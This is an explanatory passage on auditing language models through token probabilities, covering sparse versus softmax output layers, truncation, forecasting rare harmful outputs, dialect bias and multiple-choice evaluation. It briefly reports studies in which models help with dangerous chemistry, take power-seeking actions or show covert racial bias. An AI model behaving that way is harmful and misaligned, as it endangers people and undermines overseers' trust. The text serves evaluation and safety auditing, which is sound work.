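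With an open-weight model, an auditor can run the network and record the probability of every token at every step. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer yields 262 million probabilities, about one gigabyte of data. The auditor can also turn reasoning on or off, choose the truncation rule, and read the scores before the output rule turns them into probabilities.

A list of 20 tokens shows much less, although it limits how probable the missing tokens can be. If the 20 together have 99.99% of the probability, no other token can have more than 0.01%. But the list doesn't show how much each missing token has.

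If a closed model had a sparse output layer, its API might return only three tokens when an auditor asked for 20. Such a short list would not prove that all other tokens had zero probability, because OpenAI warns that its API may return fewer tokens than requested. The auditor could add up the three probabilities, but rounding could produce a total of 1 even if other tokens had small nonzero probabilities.

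The auditor also needs to know how the software chooses from the distribution. Google says its API has ignored the temperature, top-p and top-k settings since Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. One user in the forum thread wrote that OpenAI's API had rejected any top-p value except 0.98 for earlier models. If so, those models used a truncation rule that users could see only through an error message. A hidden truncation rule may exclude many tokens, but an outsider can't tell which ones.

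### What an exact zero excludes

Zero probabilities matter to auditors because a widely used model generates so much text that even very unlikely tokens can appear. A token with a probability of exactly zero at every step will never occur, but one with a probability of one in a million at every step will occur about 1,000 times in a billion steps, which is only two million answers of 500 tokens each. Even at one in a billion, a token has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in that many steps.

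Sampling can't show that a token has zero probability. If an auditor draws a million tokens at the same step and never sees the one in question, its probability could still be as high as about three in a million (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a probability above one in a billion would take about three billion draws. With a sparse open-weight model, the auditor could run the network once and see directly whether the probability is zero.

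That zero applies to only one context, however, and a billion steps in normal use involve many contexts. Suppose a sparse model gives a token zero probability at 999 million steps and a probability of 0.1% at the other million. The expected number of occurrences is 1,000, the same as for the softmax model. To rule out the token in deployment, an auditor would have to show that it has zero probability in every context users might create, including untested ones.

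The zero also depends on the weights. Fine-tuning changes a model's scores, and so can compressing the weights to reduce running costs. Even rounding differences between computers could move a token across the cut-off if its score is very close to it. An auditor who can see the scores can check how far below the cut-off the token is, and so how large a change in score would give it a nonzero probability.

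Decoding settings can also return tokens to an entmax list. Raising the temperature did so in the worked example, and a setting like OpenAI's `logit_bias` can do so by letting a developer add up to 100 points to a token's score before sampling.

Finally, the zero applies to one exact token. A model that cannot write "Sydney" at one step might still name the city later, describe it without naming it, or write "Syd" followed by "ney" if its vocabulary contains those pieces. An auditor concerned about dangerous instructions has the same problem on a larger scale, because such instructions can be worded in a great many ways.

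Truncating a softmax distribution also excludes tokens, but only while the truncation is on, and anyone who controls the software can turn it off. Removing a learned zero is harder because it requires changing the model's weights or its output rule, though anyone can do either with an open-weight model.

Developers can exclude a token more directly by using `logit_bias` to subtract 100 from its score, which OpenAI describes as a ban. Under softmax, this reduces a probability of 50% to about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The token is still possible, but we wouldn't expect to see it in any realistic amount of use. Unlike a learned zero, the ban applies in every context where the developer uses it, though it covers only one token.

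Developers can rule out whole answers by restricting the output format, with either a softmax or a sparse model. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature ensures that a response matches a schema supplied by the developer. In an example from Google, the schema allows only "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral" as labels for a restaurant review. This works for forms and classifications but not for ordinary conversation, where nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance.

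### Estimating outputs too rare to see

When an auditor can't rule out an output, the next best option is to estimate how often it will happen. Low probabilities help because they can reveal a risk before anyone has seen the output, but a sparse model replaces many of them with zeros.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting deployment failures from a much smaller test. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output or behavior. For a specific output, they could calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They then looked at how the highest values of p rose with the number of prompts.

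They used results from the statistics of extremes, which also help engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They converted each probability to a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

The highest score tends to rise by the same amount each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten. The researchers fitted a straight line to the highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

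In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, suppose the tenth-highest probability is one in 100 million and the highest is one in 100,000. Their scores are −2.91 and −2.44. About one prompt in 100 reaches the first score and one in 1,000 reaches the second, so a tenfold increase in prompts raises the highest score by about 0.47. Extending the line gives:

| Number of prompts | Highest expected score | Highest expected probability |
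|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.44 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | −1.97 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | −1.50 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.03 | 6% |

The auditor would probably never see the harmful output in the original test, even after sampling several answers to each prompt. But the trend suggests that among a million prompts, at least one would produce it about 6% of the time.

Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of undesirable behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so people who deliberately search for a harmful prompt may find one much sooner than forecast.

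If a sparse model gave the output zero probability for all 1,000 prompts, the auditor would have no trend to extrapolate. The auditor would know that the model could not produce that exact output from those prompts. But as many as 0.3% of other prompts could still give it a nonzero probability (at 95% confidence), and the auditor could not tell from the zeros how high that probability might be.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that are rare because few inputs produce them. Their small transformers, with one, two or four layers, always wrote the highest-scoring token, so all of the randomness came from the input. They tried to estimate how often random inputs would lead a model to write a particular token. They measured the true rates, which ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model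 on more than four billion inputs.

Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples of the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton tried two alternatives. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make a given token more likely, then corrects the estimate for that deliberate selection. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or scores on ordinary inputs, then uses it to estimate how often the token would rank first. Both were better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate.

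These methods use a model's scores, which a sparse output layer still computes. An auditor with the weights could therefore apply the methods to a sparse model. Extrapolation might work less well, however, because entmax training does little to separate the scores of excluded tokens. An auditor who saw only the final probabilities could not use these methods.

A softmax model with truncation is more convenient to audit, because software such as vLLM can still report the original probability of a token that truncation excludes. An auditor who sees a probability of one in a million in one context can then look for other contexts where the token is more likely.

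### Bias in the low probabilities

Some audits for bias also rely on tokens that a model would rarely write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to words that might describe the speaker, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

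The models associated African American English with words that were much more negative, even though the prompts never mentioned race. When the prompts asked about Black people directly, the associations were far more positive. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose a death sentence over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants whose statements were in African American English, compared with 22.8% for standard English.

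An audit like this needs only relative probabilities, so a word can be informative even if it is never the most likely continuation. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02% after one text and 0.01% after the other, it is twice as likely after the first. A sparse model might give it zero both times, leaving nothing to compare. The model might still have the same association, which could affect its choice between two sentences in a trial.

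### First-token probabilities and written answers

Auditors often use multiple-choice questions because they can read a model's preferences from the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C", without generating an answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answer probabilities on public opinion surveys with the responses of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

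Reading a model's multiple-choice answer from its first-token probabilities assumes that the most probable letter is the answer the model would give. Xinpeng Wang, Bolei Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *"My Answer is C"*, using survey questions and open chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They compared the most probable letter with the option chosen in the model's full written answer. The two differed in more than 60% of cases for some models.

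The probabilities a chat model gives to answer letters as its first token can differ from the answer it writes, partly because chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure" or decline to answer. Suppose the first token has a 99.5% probability of being "Sure", 0.4% of being "A" and 0.1% of being "C". An auditor who looks only at the letters would conclude, from 0.5% of the probability, that the model prefers A to C by four to one, yet the model might go on to write "Sure, my answer is C." Instructing the models to begin with a letter did not remove the mismatch.

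A sparse output layer might prevent this mistake. If it gave both letters zero probability, the auditor would have nothing to rank and would have to read the full answer. With softmax, an auditor can get the same warning by checking whether the letters' probabilities add up to nearly 100%.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues found that where the two methods disagreed, the written answers also changed less when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. When the mismatch exceeded 50%, written answers were more robust to reordering than even first-token probabilities corrected for a preference for certain letters.

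Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) later started the model's answer for it with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that the next token would naturally be a letter. This made first-token results more accurate and better calibrated, and they often matched those from full written answers. Auditors can still do this with open-weight models, but Google's API has rejected requests that do so since Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

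The first token is even less useful with reasoning models, because it usually begins their reasoning. An auditor could read the probabilities of the letters after the reasoning is finished, but they would apply only to that reasoning. A second run might reach a different conclusion and give it just as high a probability.

For these models, the auditor has to ask the same question many times and count the written answers. Estimating a preference to within two percentage points can take about 2,400 answers. If the model gives a particular answer once in 10,000 runs, the auditor needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 answers to one request, depending on the model. Google tells Gemini 4 users not to request more than one at a time, so an auditor would have to send 30,000 separate requests.
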